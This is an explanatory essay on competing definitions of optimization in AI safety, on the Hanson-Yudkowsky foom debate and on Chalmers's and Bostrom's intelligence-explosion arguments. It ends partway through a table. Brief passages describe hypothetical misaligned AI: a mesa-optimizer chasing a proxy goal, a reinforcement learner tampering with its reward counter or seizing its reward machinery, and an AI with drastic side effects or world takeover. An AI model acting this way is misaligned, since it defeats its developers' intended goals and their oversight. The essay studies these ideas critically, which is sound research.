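Yudkowsky's solution was to ask whether attributing goals to something shortens the description of what happens. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a jumbled sequence of heads and tails. Writing down the sequence takes 30 bits. You could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly this sequence, but specifying what it wanted also takes 30 bits, so the claim doesn't shorten the description. Now suppose Deep Blue beats 100 opponents in a row. The short statement "It is trying to win" lets you predict all 100 results, though hardly any of the moves.

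According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, it is useful to describe something as optimizing when we can predict the final result but not the steps that lead to it, and no simpler mechanical account is available. A shorter description is not enough, because a coin that always lands heads is also easy to describe, and "it always lands heads" describes it without mentioning a goal.

This mostly deals with after-the-fact stories, but it makes optimization depend on the observer. Yudkowsky accepted that a powerful enough mind might not need to think of people as having goals, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine. He described this as a fact more about what the observer knows than about the physical system. Some systems also have no consistent ranking to find. In evolution, one variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, and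 Yudkowsky said a process going round such a cycle is not optimizing.

A second choice is which outcomes to count as possible, and it can change the score enormously. The Corolla gets an astronomical score when compared with every arrangement of its atoms, but a much lower one when compared only with working vehicles. Tyler gave the example of searching for the shortest program that reproduces the human genome. Raising the limit on program size from one gigabyte to ten probably doesn't change how hard the search is, but it adds about 72 billion bits to the score, because there are 2^72,000,000,000 times as many possible programs.

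The more you already know about a system, the fewer bits of optimization you measure, so the result also depends on prior knowledge. Altair imagines a rocket that carries rock samples from a distant planet back to Earth. Its arrival is very surprising if the samples could have been anywhere in the space between, less surprising if you know how much energy its fuel holds, and even less if you know its starting point and possible orbits. He concludes that there is not always an objective way to measure optimization, because the result depends on what you choose to measure against.

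Yudkowsky's measure can also give a low score to a system that puts a great deal of effort into a coarse goal. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only aim is that a particular coin should not land heads on its next flip. The AI might vaporise the coin and build a structure around the sun to power endless checks that the coin was gone. It would still score only about one bit, so the score would not help anyone worried about the system's side effects.

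### Bottle caps, balls and trees

Daniel Filan wanted a definition that could be checked by reading a system's code, without running it. He worried that someone might train an AI to act well in some environment without realising that the result was itself an optimizer, with aims that only resembled the intended ones. A definition based on what an observer finds hard to predict doesn't help here, because someone who has the code can compute the behaviour directly.

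*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) argued against an alternative definition, under which a system optimizes something to the extent that there is much more of it than if the system were absent or doing something random. A bottle cap would meet this definition because the water would spill or evaporate without it, but the cap is just a rigid object, and its designer did the optimizing. Filan credited the example to Abram Demski and conceded that it does not defeat Yudkowsky's version, since "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of the cap than anything about goals.

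Filan's second example was his own liver, which is too complicated for the simple mechanical description. Without his liver he would die and stop earning money, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer. By the tempting definition, his liver is optimizing his bank balance, which seems plainly wrong. Filan had no replacement, but he thought a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system. Reviewing the post later, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had found such a definition.

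In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), the researcher Alex Flint instead defined optimization in terms of a whole system and its possible starting points. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes and comes back if you push it a little way up. A growing tree also qualifies, because seeds can develop into trees from many positions and soils, and a tree keeps growing if a branch breaks off.

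A capped bottle does not qualify, because the cap keeps water in but would not move it back inside if it started out on the table. Filan's liver does not qualify for a similar reason. If a thief emptied his bank account, his liver would do nothing to refill it.

Flint's definition also deals more directly with explanations made up after the fact. You can always take the one path a system followed and claim that it was aiming for wherever it ended up. It is much harder to make that claim fit many different starting points and disturbances. But someone still has to choose which disturbances count, since a ball leaves the valley if you kick it hard enough. The definition also doesn't provide what Filan had asked for, because it is based on a system's behaviour and not on its internal workings.

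Altair's definition of optimization covers both a ball and a chess champion, which some readers will find strange. He defended this breadth by separating optimization from agency. In his account, a system optimizes whenever it moves up some ranking of its states, even if nothing in it represents that ranking or has preferences. When a reader objected that a solar flare would probably qualify, he agreed that it might. Agents, which form beliefs and choose actions, are one type of optimizer, and he expects the really dangerous AIs to be agents. He thinks researchers would understand agents better if they first agreed on the simpler, more general idea of optimization.

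Altair also prefers to score the change between two states, by subtracting the earlier state's score from the later one's. Yudkowsky scored only the outcome, so even a middling state picked at random gets about one bit. Under Altair's measure, going from one head to three gains 2.81 bits, doing nothing gains zero, and going backwards gives a negative number. This fits the ordinary idea of improvement better, but it still depends on a chosen ranking and a chosen set of probabilities. Altair admits that a ranking invented to match what the system did would make anything look like a strong optimizer, though he regards this as a solved problem.

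### The same word in machine learning

Machine learning researchers already used "optimizer" for the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, examined what happens if the trained model is also an optimizer. They called such a model a "mesa-optimizer", with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta", and called the training algorithm the "base optimizer". The main concern, which Hubinger discussed on Filan's podcast AXRP in 2021, is that the model's goal may differ from the one its developers used to select it.

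Suppose developers train a model to find the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green lamp hangs over the exit. A model that plans routes to green lamps will get a perfect score. If someone then hangs the lamp in a dead end, the model will plan a good route to the dead end instead of the exit. It still plans as well as before, so a test of general ability would not reveal the problem.

Hubinger and colleagues needed a definition that depends on what happens inside the model. As Altair quotes it, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective that is explicitly represented within it. They used the bottle cap to show why looking at effects is not enough. Altair considers their definition far too restrictive for his purposes. Applying three of the definitions to the same four cases shows how far apart they are:

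| Case | Yudkowsky (prediction by goals) | Flint (return to a target) | Hubinger and colleagues (internal search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No, simple physics predicts it | Yes | No |
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Growing tree | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Chess program that searches moves | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky's and Hubinger's criteria both count the chess program as an optimizer, since its goal and its search are written in the code. A large neural network is harder to classify, because nobody wrote its inner workings and they are difficult to read. It might steer reliably towards some result by following many learned habits, without any explicit search. Yudkowsky's criterion could count such a network as an optimizer but Hubinger's would not, although it might do as much damage as a network that does search explicitly.

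In *Two Senses of "Optimizer"* (2019), Joar Skalse pointed out another ambiguity in the word, which can mean either a program that solves a mathematical problem or a system that acts on the world to bring something about. A route planner that gets better at finding short routes will not necessarily start closing roads to make the routes even shorter. If an argument doesn't define the word, its meaning can shift from the first sense to the second without anyone noticing.

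Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) is about a similar slide. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that tells the training algorithm how well it did. People often say that such a system "optimizes reward", and conclude that a very capable one would want reward and might seize control of the machine that hands it out. Turner argued that this mistakes the role of reward in training. In the simplest methods, each update has roughly this form:

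change in weights = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

In Turner's account, reward is a multiplier that determines how strongly training reinforces whatever the model just did, even if nothing in the model represents the reward. If a cleaning robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the processes that led it to do so. Training cannot strengthen a habit of tampering with the reward counter if the robot never tampered with it. Turner therefore expected that, by default, the robot would end up with goals related to what it did in training rather than the goal of getting reward.

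Turner's argument shows that training a system with reward does not by itself imply that the system will pursue reward. The argument does not rule this out, and Turner did not claim that it did. A model that has learned how its training works might come to aim for a high score, especially if it found ways to tamper with the score during training and training reinforced them. Saying that training "optimizes for" reward therefore does not settle which goals a model has learned, and experiments are needed to find out.

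### Three meanings of "optimization power"

Dovetail's *Optimization*, a guide to terms from the research group that Altair founded, reports general agreement that optimization is a core concept in theoretical AI safety, but no agreement on what it is, formally or intuitively. Dovetail uses "optimization" for the general phenomenon and "optimizing system" for anything that moves up a ranking. It reserves "optimizer" for cases where you can trace the effect to one region of the system, as you can with a rocket but not with a ball in a valley.

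Dovetail defines "optimization power" differently from Yudkowsky. Power in physics means energy per unit of time, so Dovetail uses the term for optimization per unit of time. The locksmith and the machine had equal power on Yudkowsky's measure, at 13.3 bits, but on Dovetail's the machine had twelve times as much because it finished in 50 seconds and the locksmith took ten minutes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the phrase in another sense, for the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent.

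## Why did Robin Hanson object to the new concepts themselves?

In 2008 Yudkowsky based a forecast about AI on the concept of optimization, although he had no measure of optimization good enough to check the forecast against. Hanson objected to this more than to any single prediction. He trusted concepts that economists had used for decades to study growth, and he saw no reason to prefer concepts that Yudkowsky had developed himself and hardly anyone else had tried to apply.

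Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued about this in a pair of posts on 23 June 2008, and resumed the argument that November and December. MIRI later collected their posts, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and both wanted somebody to work on making it friendly. Hanson even thought that after the next great transition the world economy would double every week to a month. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

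Somebody who knows only the word "foom" would probably miss some of this agreement. Yudkowsky's definition of December 2008 required the increase in ability to be both fast, taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and local, happening in one AI rather than across an economy. He described Hanson's own forecast as a "collective FOOM". The two men were therefore arguing mostly about whether the increase would be local.

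### The protected level

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the concept of a protected level, the part of an improving system that improves the rest but stays the same itself. In biology, the protected level is natural selection, which produced cats but does not work any better when cats improve. Its basic cycle has changed only a few times, for example when sex began to recombine the genes of two parents.

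In human progress, the brain is the protected level. Writing and the scientific method changed how people think, but Yudkowsky considered their effect shallow compared with what the brain does unaided. As an example, he suggested that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would not get them far, because they lack human brains.

An AI that could rewrite itself down to its machine code could change every part of itself that searches for improvements. It would still depend on fixed laws of physics, but those laws are not part of what does the searching.

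Yudkowsky compared such an AI to a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to the distance it has covered. The wheelbarrow is the exponential case (p = 1) of the growth equation, while a labourer who pushes at a constant speed is the straight-line case.

On this view, economists are wrong to extend past growth curves into the future, because every point on those curves comes from a time when whatever was making the improvements hardly changed. Yudkowsky was willing to use the curves for smaller changes. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy's doubling time would fall to about seven years. He thought it absurd to forecast the same one-month doubling time regardless of whether the next invention was the drugs or a self-improving AI.

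Hanson replied that he had not done this. His estimate was unconditional and covered all the innovations that might come next. He had never claimed that they would all have the same effect, so this part of the quarrel was a misunderstanding.

A harder problem is that the wheelbarrow's speed is assumed to rise in proportion to distance. Each further gain in intelligence might instead take exponentially more rewriting than the last. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on the human line and did not seem to need exponentially more time for each step. That is evidence about how one process got from apes to people, but it is little evidence of how hard it is to go beyond people, or of what happens when a program edits its own code. Yudkowsky himself called all this "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. He rejected Hanson's historical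 comparisons as too superficial, but relied on one himself where his own argument most needed support.

### Hanson's historical test

Hanson answered on the same day with *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (Hanson, 2008). He read Yudkowsky as claiming that an innovation's effect on growth depends mostly on which of three ranks it belongs to:

1. A new dominant optimization process, such as natural selection, human brains with culture, or an AI with the full range of human abilities.
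2. A change in how such a process works, such as cells and sex in biology, or writing and science in human history.
3. An ordinary innovation that opens the way to others.

If so, growth should have jumped most when natural selection and human culture began, much less with cells, sex, writing and science, and least with everything else. Hanson compared this prediction with five major events in the fossil record. The last column gives Yudkowsky's reading of the same events, from a post he wrote in November.

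| Event | Billion years ago | Did it change how evolution works? (Yudkowsky) |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | A matter of taste |
| Filamentous prokaryotes (simple cells in chains) | 3.5 | No, and not interesting |
| Single-celled eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 1.8 | No, and not interesting |
| Eukaryotes that reproduce sexually | 1.1 | Yes, the clearest case |
| Metazoans (animals with many cells) | 0.6 | Not much, though it opened a huge range of new designs |

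Hanson counted perhaps two of the five at the second rank and none at the first. He admitted that the fossil record is poor and concluded only that it "doesn't strongly support" the ranking.

Even this conclusion may be too strong. Natural selection must have begun before anything as complicated as a cell existed, and human culture is far too recent to stand out in a list of events hundreds of millions of years apart, so the list would probably contain no first-rank events even if Yudkowsky's ranking were correct. Commenters on the post also thought Hanson underrated the traces people have left. One pointed out that the large mammals of North America disappeared at roughly the time people arrived.

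Hanson had better data for the last three transitions, which he listed as the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Growth rates seemed to have jumped by similar amounts each time, but the theory implies that the jump should have been far larger for humans than for the other two. He also thought the theory got the causes wrong. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but could hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. More plausibly, people slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places before industry without being especially useful. Hanson guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

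These are factual claims that historians could in principle settle. Hanson acknowledged that the causes of the transitions were hotly disputed, and he called his own account of industry a guess. Still, he had shown that the theory depended on writing and science having had a larger effect than the evidence plainly supports. He applied the lesson to AI, arguing that a system with full power to rewrite itself may lack the wisdom to make useful changes.

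### Did the theory predict anything?

Yudkowsky replied that he was being "overinterpreted" and that farming hadn't crossed his mind when he was listing major innovations. When he tried to fit it in, he described people learning to sow seeds and then multiplying a hundredfold, though badly fed. Later their surplus crops supported governments, cities and specialists, and people in the cities invented writing. In this account, farming came before writing, as it did in Hanson's, and sped up progress by increasing the number of brains without changing the brain itself.

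Yudkowsky had written that after rare changes such as sex or science, "everything proceeds faster from there". Hanson then asked why, if Yudkowsky did not mean that such changes caused the known speed-ups in history, we should expect a change of that kind to cause one in the future.

Yudkowsky did not answer at length until November. He said he had not thought to derive predictions about growth from his theory, because growth was a poor guide to what he cared about. For example, a new type of wolf that hunts better but burns more energy could replace the old type and leave fewer wolves alive. Somebody counting wolves would see a decline, even though natural selection had produced a better hunter. Better weapons might reduce human populations in the same way. He preferred to ask how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, which is hard to tell from fossils.

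He also broke the speed of optimization into three parts: how good the nearby options are, how many resources go into searching them, and how much searching those resources allow. An innovation that doesn't change the improver can still be enormous if it opens up a rich set of new options, and growth can even be exponential while the improver stays the same. Changes to the improver are rare, he said, partly because evolution cannot adopt something for a benefit that arrives a thousand generations later. Most of the historical record therefore reflects ordinary innovations.

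This is a reasonable defence, and Hanson accepted part of it. He suggested they agree that an innovation's "oomph" depends on a lot more than whether it changes the improver. But if the historical record mostly shows what happens without changes to the improver, we can learn little from it about what happens with them, and Yudkowsky's theory loses most of the support it might have had from history.

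Some of the remaining disagreement was only about classification. Yudkowsky could not decide whether cells had changed evolution itself or just its options. When he reached DNA, he proposed counting any drastic enough change of options as a change to evolution itself, and remarked that "our abstractions are already breaking down". Fossil evidence could not settle the question, because the answer depended on where he drew the line.

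Hanson told Yudkowsky that if he could not connect his concepts to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky thought this depended on how hard the questions were that he used them to answer. Predicting the next doubling time would require a close fit to data, but he wanted to ask only obvious questions, such as whether there should be rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period. His other example was whether optimization falls within the narrow range that would allow a smooth, soft takeoff. That question isn't obvious, because the answer depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and he had no data on that.

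### Engelbart's tools

Hanson opened the November debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to use its tools to improve its tools, and to keep the results to itself until it can dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve one another. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had seen decades ahead in detail, and his team spent years using its own tools to make better ones, but the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern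 software would have helped the team much, because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. He asked why anyone who finds UberTool unreasonable should find it more reasonable that a small team of AIs could improve itself and take over the world.

Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He gave the core of his answer in a comment before writing a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". The comment emphasized "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought that this, together with the compounding advantage of earlier wins, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Like the programmer whose better tools never speed up her thinking, Engelbart's team improved its tools but not the brains that did most of the work.

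Hanson wasn't sure he understood "recursivity", and did not see why AIs would have more of a compounding advantage than a team of people with tools. The word does describe a real difference between Engelbart's team and a program that rewrites itself. But that difference alone doesn't answer Hanson's point about thousands of small insights, because a fully recursive program could still have to find them one at a time. How many it needs, and how fast it could find them without a community of users, are questions of fact.

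In the same exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky had a purely verbal dispute over the word "unfriendly". In a post titled "Friendliness Factors", Hanson had listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, such as unequal resources, secrecy and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. He used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate. Yudkowsky objected that "Friendly" describes an AI's goals, and that a mind could be more powerful than all others and still be Friendly. Hanson reworded the sentence, and Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list.

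### Which concepts deserve trust?

By this point each man thought the other was using the wrong categories. Yudkowsky had called Hanson's comparisons "surface analogies" and contrasted them with his own reasoning about causes. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson rejected the contrast, arguing that any general concept drops some details and keeps others, and that what it should keep depends on its purpose. To judge how burdensome a hammer would be in a tool kit, you need to know its volume and mass. To decide whether to hold it up in a lightning storm, you need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. Comparing a hammer with a mask by colour and texture is superficial if you are packing a bag, but highly relevant if you are decorating a wall.

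By that standard, a record of usefulness for similar purposes counts in a concept's favour, but "depth" does not. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden speed-up in the growth of a system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing concepts for that kind of growth.

Yudkowsky's reply, *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), argued that choosing a category takes causal reasoning. A thin pin ten feet long has little volume or mass, but it would be very awkward to carry in a tool kit. Hanson's "volume and mass" left out shape, which you notice only when you imagine packing the pin. Similarly, you can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates either from past deaths or from knowing what its poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle. Only the second method would work for a poison nobody had drunk before.

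Yudkowsky's sharpest complaint was about Hanson's use of "singularity" for the arrival of human brains, farming and industry, and for the future arrival of machine intelligence. Yudkowsky said that using one word for all of these was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there", because the shared name suggests that the next case will resemble the others. He had a point, although a commenter noted that his own term "optimization process" was just as broad. Readers of the 2013 book edition may miss how much the dispute was about this word, because the edition changed several uses of "singularity" to "transition" and renamed Yudkowsky's June post from "Optimization and the Singularity" to "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion".

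On 3 December Hanson turned his preference into a rule. People should not invent concepts that apply only to distant things, and should make sure that the concepts they use are also useful for nearer ones, according to the summary by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*. Hanson's example was prediction markets, where people bet on future events. When companies asked him whether such markets could forecast the distant future, he said yes, but that anyone with doubts should test them on events whose outcomes would soon be known.

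Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have handled the arrival of human intelligence, using only concepts that somebody could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that some possible observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. The origin of life is an even harder case, because for billions of years nothing in the universe had copied itself with errors and let the better copies spread, so nobody could have predicted birds and squirrels from past trends. But Yudkowsky admitted that he might not have foreseen them either, and could easily imagine himself expecting the first replicator to stop spreading at the walls of its tidal pool. Most people who reason about causes would also fail to predict unprecedented events, and a rule can be worth following even if it fails in the rarest cases.

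The rule also doesn't specify what counts as a test. Growth economists had tested their concepts on farms, firms and countries, all run by human brains. Hanson could not assume that those tests carry over to software that can copy itself, because that was part of what the two men disagreed about. His later essay *Vet Abstractions* (Hanson) suggests some methods, such as checking a concept against examples and comparing its results with those of overlapping concepts, and calls the failure to do this his "main criticism" of discussions of AI risk. A commenter replied that respected scholars had vetted medicine for centuries before 1900 and got most of it wrong, because they had no experiments to correct them.

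### Ngo's objection in 2021

The debate continued on and off for years. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a live rematch in June 2011, Hanson's 2014 post "I Still Don't Get Foom", and a 2017 exchange about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. By 2021, the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data, had given people a new reason to revisit the debate.

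In a series of online conversations with Yudkowsky that year, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a version of Hanson's objection. Ngo said that the early writing on recursive self-improvement relied too much on one "very powerful abstraction" and paid too little attention to how such abstractions become messier in the real world. He thought that AI would make substantial progress before any takeoff driven by self-improvement.

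Yudkowsky answered that you learn very little from "the world is messy" unless you can say in which direction the mess pushes. Ngo thought it pushes away from whatever the abstraction predicts. Yudkowsky then said his mistake had been to make a correct argument about the wrong subject. A company that worries about serving a million users may have a sound theory of how to do it, but fail first because it never managed to hire enough programmers. In AI, developers had got powerful capabilities by "throwing 10,000 TPUs" (Google's AI chips) at a problem. He said this let them do without recursive self-improvement, but did not show that the argument about it was false.

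Ngo thought the difference was mostly semantic. He pointed out that the original argument had relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would make the abstraction much less relevant. With that premise included, a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect argument. Yudkowsky replied "Sure", and said that people should learn to state such premises.

This concession matters more than who was right about messiness. A forecast depends on the premise that no alternative will arrive first. Hanson's rule could not have shown which alternative was coming, but it would have been a reason to give more weight to the possibility of one.

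Yudkowsky also said he had "always" meant self-improvement as a way for an AI to go much further once it was capable enough, not as his account of how AI would reach human level. His 2008 posts partly support this, since he wrote in them that a weak AI could not improve itself significantly. But he meant the seed AI he planned in 1999 to reach and pass human level by rewriting itself. In 2021 he still held that a sufficiently smart AI would foom if people lost control of it, and he called that argument "unfalsified". Deep learning had not tested it, because no AI had yet met the condition.

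### Scoring the predictions

About fifteen years after the debate, readers on LessWrong tried to work out whose predictions had held up. Four of the questions they considered are fairly concrete:

| Question | Hanson in the debate | Yudkowsky in the debate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Language models learn from text and have no need of it |
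| Will AI come before emulations, meaning software copies of scanned human brains? | Probably not | Probably | AI is far ahead |
| Will improvements spread easily between AI projects? | Yes, as designs converge | Not easily | Most developers use the same basic design, and techniques spread |
| What matters most for progress? | Knowledge and computing power | Better algorithms | Computing power grew enormously, and algorithms improved too |

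Yudkowsky did better on Cyc and emulations, and Hanson did better on the spread of improvements. A reader who searched the book for predictions gave Hanson a slight overall lead, or a large one if you weight the questions differently. Others who read the same posts thought Yudkowsky did better.

That reader also took the results as support for Hanson's rule, but the record is more mixed. Hanson expected designs to converge because most technologies start in a wide variety of forms and then settle on one, which is a good example of applying a tested concept. But he also applied standard methods to emulation. He accepted the view of most older AI researchers that hand-coded AI was many decades away, combined it with trend projections that put emulation two to six decades off, and guessed that emulation would come first.

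The question about algorithms shows how the vocabulary makes scoring difficult. Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. Since then, nearly all the impressive systems have needed vast computing power to train, which seems to count strongly against him. But a trained model takes far less computing power to run than it took to train. Some readers gave him partial credit on the view that the algorithm includes the model's weights, which makes training a brute-force search for a good algorithm. He gets much less credit if "algorithm" means only the code that people write.

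The word "insight" causes similar trouble. Hanson expected progress to come from many small contributions, while Yudkowsky gave more weight to a few deep ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which resembles Hanson's view. Others see GPT-4 as one simple design, the transformer, plus a great deal of computing power and engineering.

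Even the spread of improvements is less clear than the table makes it look. Yudkowsky predicted that it would be hard for AIs to trade "cognitive content". Developers can merge two models by averaging their weights if both started from the same early training, but generally not if the models were trained separately. One reader counted merging as evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction, while others pointed out that developers usually train each new model from scratch and counted that in his favour.

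Nobody can yet tell whether Yudkowsky was right about foom, the claim that gave the debate its name. He said it would begin once an AI was capable enough, but gave neither a date nor a test for "enough", so the years without a foom don't count against him. Hanson's estimate that foom had a less than 1% chance is also hard to fault, because rapid progress shared among several companies is closer to what he expected than to Yudkowsky's scenario of a single AI in a basement.

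The protected level, which was meant to distinguish the two futures, works best when an improver is either almost entirely fixed or entirely open to change. A company whose current model writes some of the code that trains the next one is in between, because part of the improver changes with every generation while the staff, chips and money still come from outside. Yudkowsky's only estimate for an intermediate case was his guess about the drugs, and he gave no method for getting from five IQ points to seven years.

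## How did philosophers restate the argument, and what changed with the words?

In its 2013 e-book of the foom debate, MIRI replaced "singularity" with "intelligence explosion" in both the title and the text of Yudkowsky's June 2008 post. In the e-book version, Yudkowsky apologises for neglecting "the latest Intelligence Explosion debate", but the web address linked at the end of the chapter still contains the old title. A later online edition, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, keeps the new title and leaves out the apology.

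The foreword to Hanson and Yudkowsky mentions only "minor updates, corrections, and additional citations", and MIRI does not appear to have explained the change elsewhere. MIRI did have reasons to want a different word. It had just removed "Singularity" from its own name, and the word had come to mean too many things.

### What "singularity" had come to mean

In 2007 Yudkowsky sorted people who used the word "Singularity" into three schools, as the philosopher David Chalmers recounts in *The Singularity* (2010). The "accelerating change" school followed Ray Kurzweil, the "event horizon" school followed Vinge, and the "intelligence explosion" school followed Good. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, while Vinge mainly argued that our models of the future would stop working. So two people could both believe in the Singularity but disagree about whether anyone could forecast what came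 after it.

Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity". The loose sense was ever faster technological change with unpredictable results, and the strict sense was a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. He used the word for a sense in between, Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. One speaker in Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity* wanted to drop the word because it was too grandiose. He said that AI smarter than people would change the world a lot, but that the change would not suddenly become infinite.

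"Intelligence explosion" avoids most of this confusion because it names only one of the three schools. It leaves out Vinge's claim about the limits of prediction, and it is less romantic. Chalmers later wrote that when he first met the word "singularity" in 1997, he was fascinated by the idea of all human history converging on a single point, and that he was a little disappointed to see it recede. The new name also commits its users to treating intelligence as a quantity that can grow by a very large factor, which "singularity" left open.

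### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers gave a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit and then wrote the paper, partly to bring the subject to academic philosophers, who had mostly ignored it. He defined three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average person.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

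His argument is that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. He did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be almost empty. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

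Good had simply asserted the step from AI+ to AI++ with the word "unquestionably". Chalmers supported it with a premise that Good left out, which he called a proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine that scores 100 designs one that scores 110, the next will score 121 and the one after that about 133. In the earlier example where each gain is half the one before, the scores never reach 120.

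The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains can approach a limit. In his reply to 26 commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series because each generation has to beat the last by at least some fixed amount. But the definitions don't show that gains of that size will continue. If the fixed amount is 5 points and the machine that scores 115 can design only one that scores 117.5, the new machine does not count as a new generation and the sequence stops. Only the proportionality thesis gives a reason to expect large enough gains to continue indefinitely.

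The thesis also does not specify how fast intelligence would increase. Chalmers described a second process, the "speed explosion", in which faster machines design faster machines, and considered it logically independent of the first. If each generation takes two years of the machine's own working time and is 10% more intelligent than the last, a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes 73 generations, or 146 years at constant speed. If each generation also runs twice as fast as the last, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all 73 are finished in less than four years. Chalmers accepted that physics would eventually stop both processes, but doubted that people are anywhere near the limit.

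Chalmers had hoped that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong, and in his reply he called this "partially successful". By his count, seven of the 26 commentators were wholehearted sceptics, and only three of those engaged with the arguments in detail. Some disputes were about the meaning of "intelligence". Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve, and so can never reach AI++. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the same computational class, which would leave plenty of room for AI++ within that class.

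Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter, since IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture develops too, so people would eventually reach AI++ without machines. Chalmers answered that 300 years at that rate adds only 90 points, which might reach AI+ but is far less than the gap between a person and a mouse. They could argue about numbers because the premises included deadlines.

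### Returns and recalcitrance

Yudkowsky restated the argument using ideas from economics, Hanson's discipline. In his 2013 technical report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which MIRI also published as the last chapter of the e-book, he wrote of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". In the definition Cunningham quotes, the investment is computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. It yields cognitive labour, which produces larger brains, faster brains or better designs for minds.

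Suppose a laboratory puts 100 units of cognitive labour into a new model, and the model then does 120 units. If the laboratory reinvests all 120 at the same rate of return, the next model does 144. If 100 units produce only 80, the series shrinks, and progress depends on labour from outside. The proportionality thesis is the claim that returns will be high enough to keep the series growing, whereas "returns on cognitive reinvestment" names a quantity that still has to be measured. The newer term also allows for different returns from, say, faster chips and better algorithms.

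Bostrom turned the same idea into a formula in *Superintelligence*, which the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) sets out in *Against the singularity hypothesis*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power here is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit from its current level. Unlike Yudkowsky's score in bits, which measures results, Bostrom's quantity measures effort. An excellent team that works for a year and achieves nothing scores no bits, but it has applied a lot of optimization power in Bostrom's sense. Under his formula, the team failed because recalcitrance was high.

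If the AI does all the design work itself, with effort proportional to its intelligence I, replacing optimization power with I turns the formula into the growth equation. The exponent p then depends only on how recalcitrance changes. The figures below start from I = 1, with the constants set to 1 and time in years. Bostrom discusses constant and falling recalcitrance. In the square-root case, recalcitrance rises.

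| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | p | I after 0.5 years | I after 0.9 years | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises as √I | dI/dt = I/√I = √I | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | quadratic |
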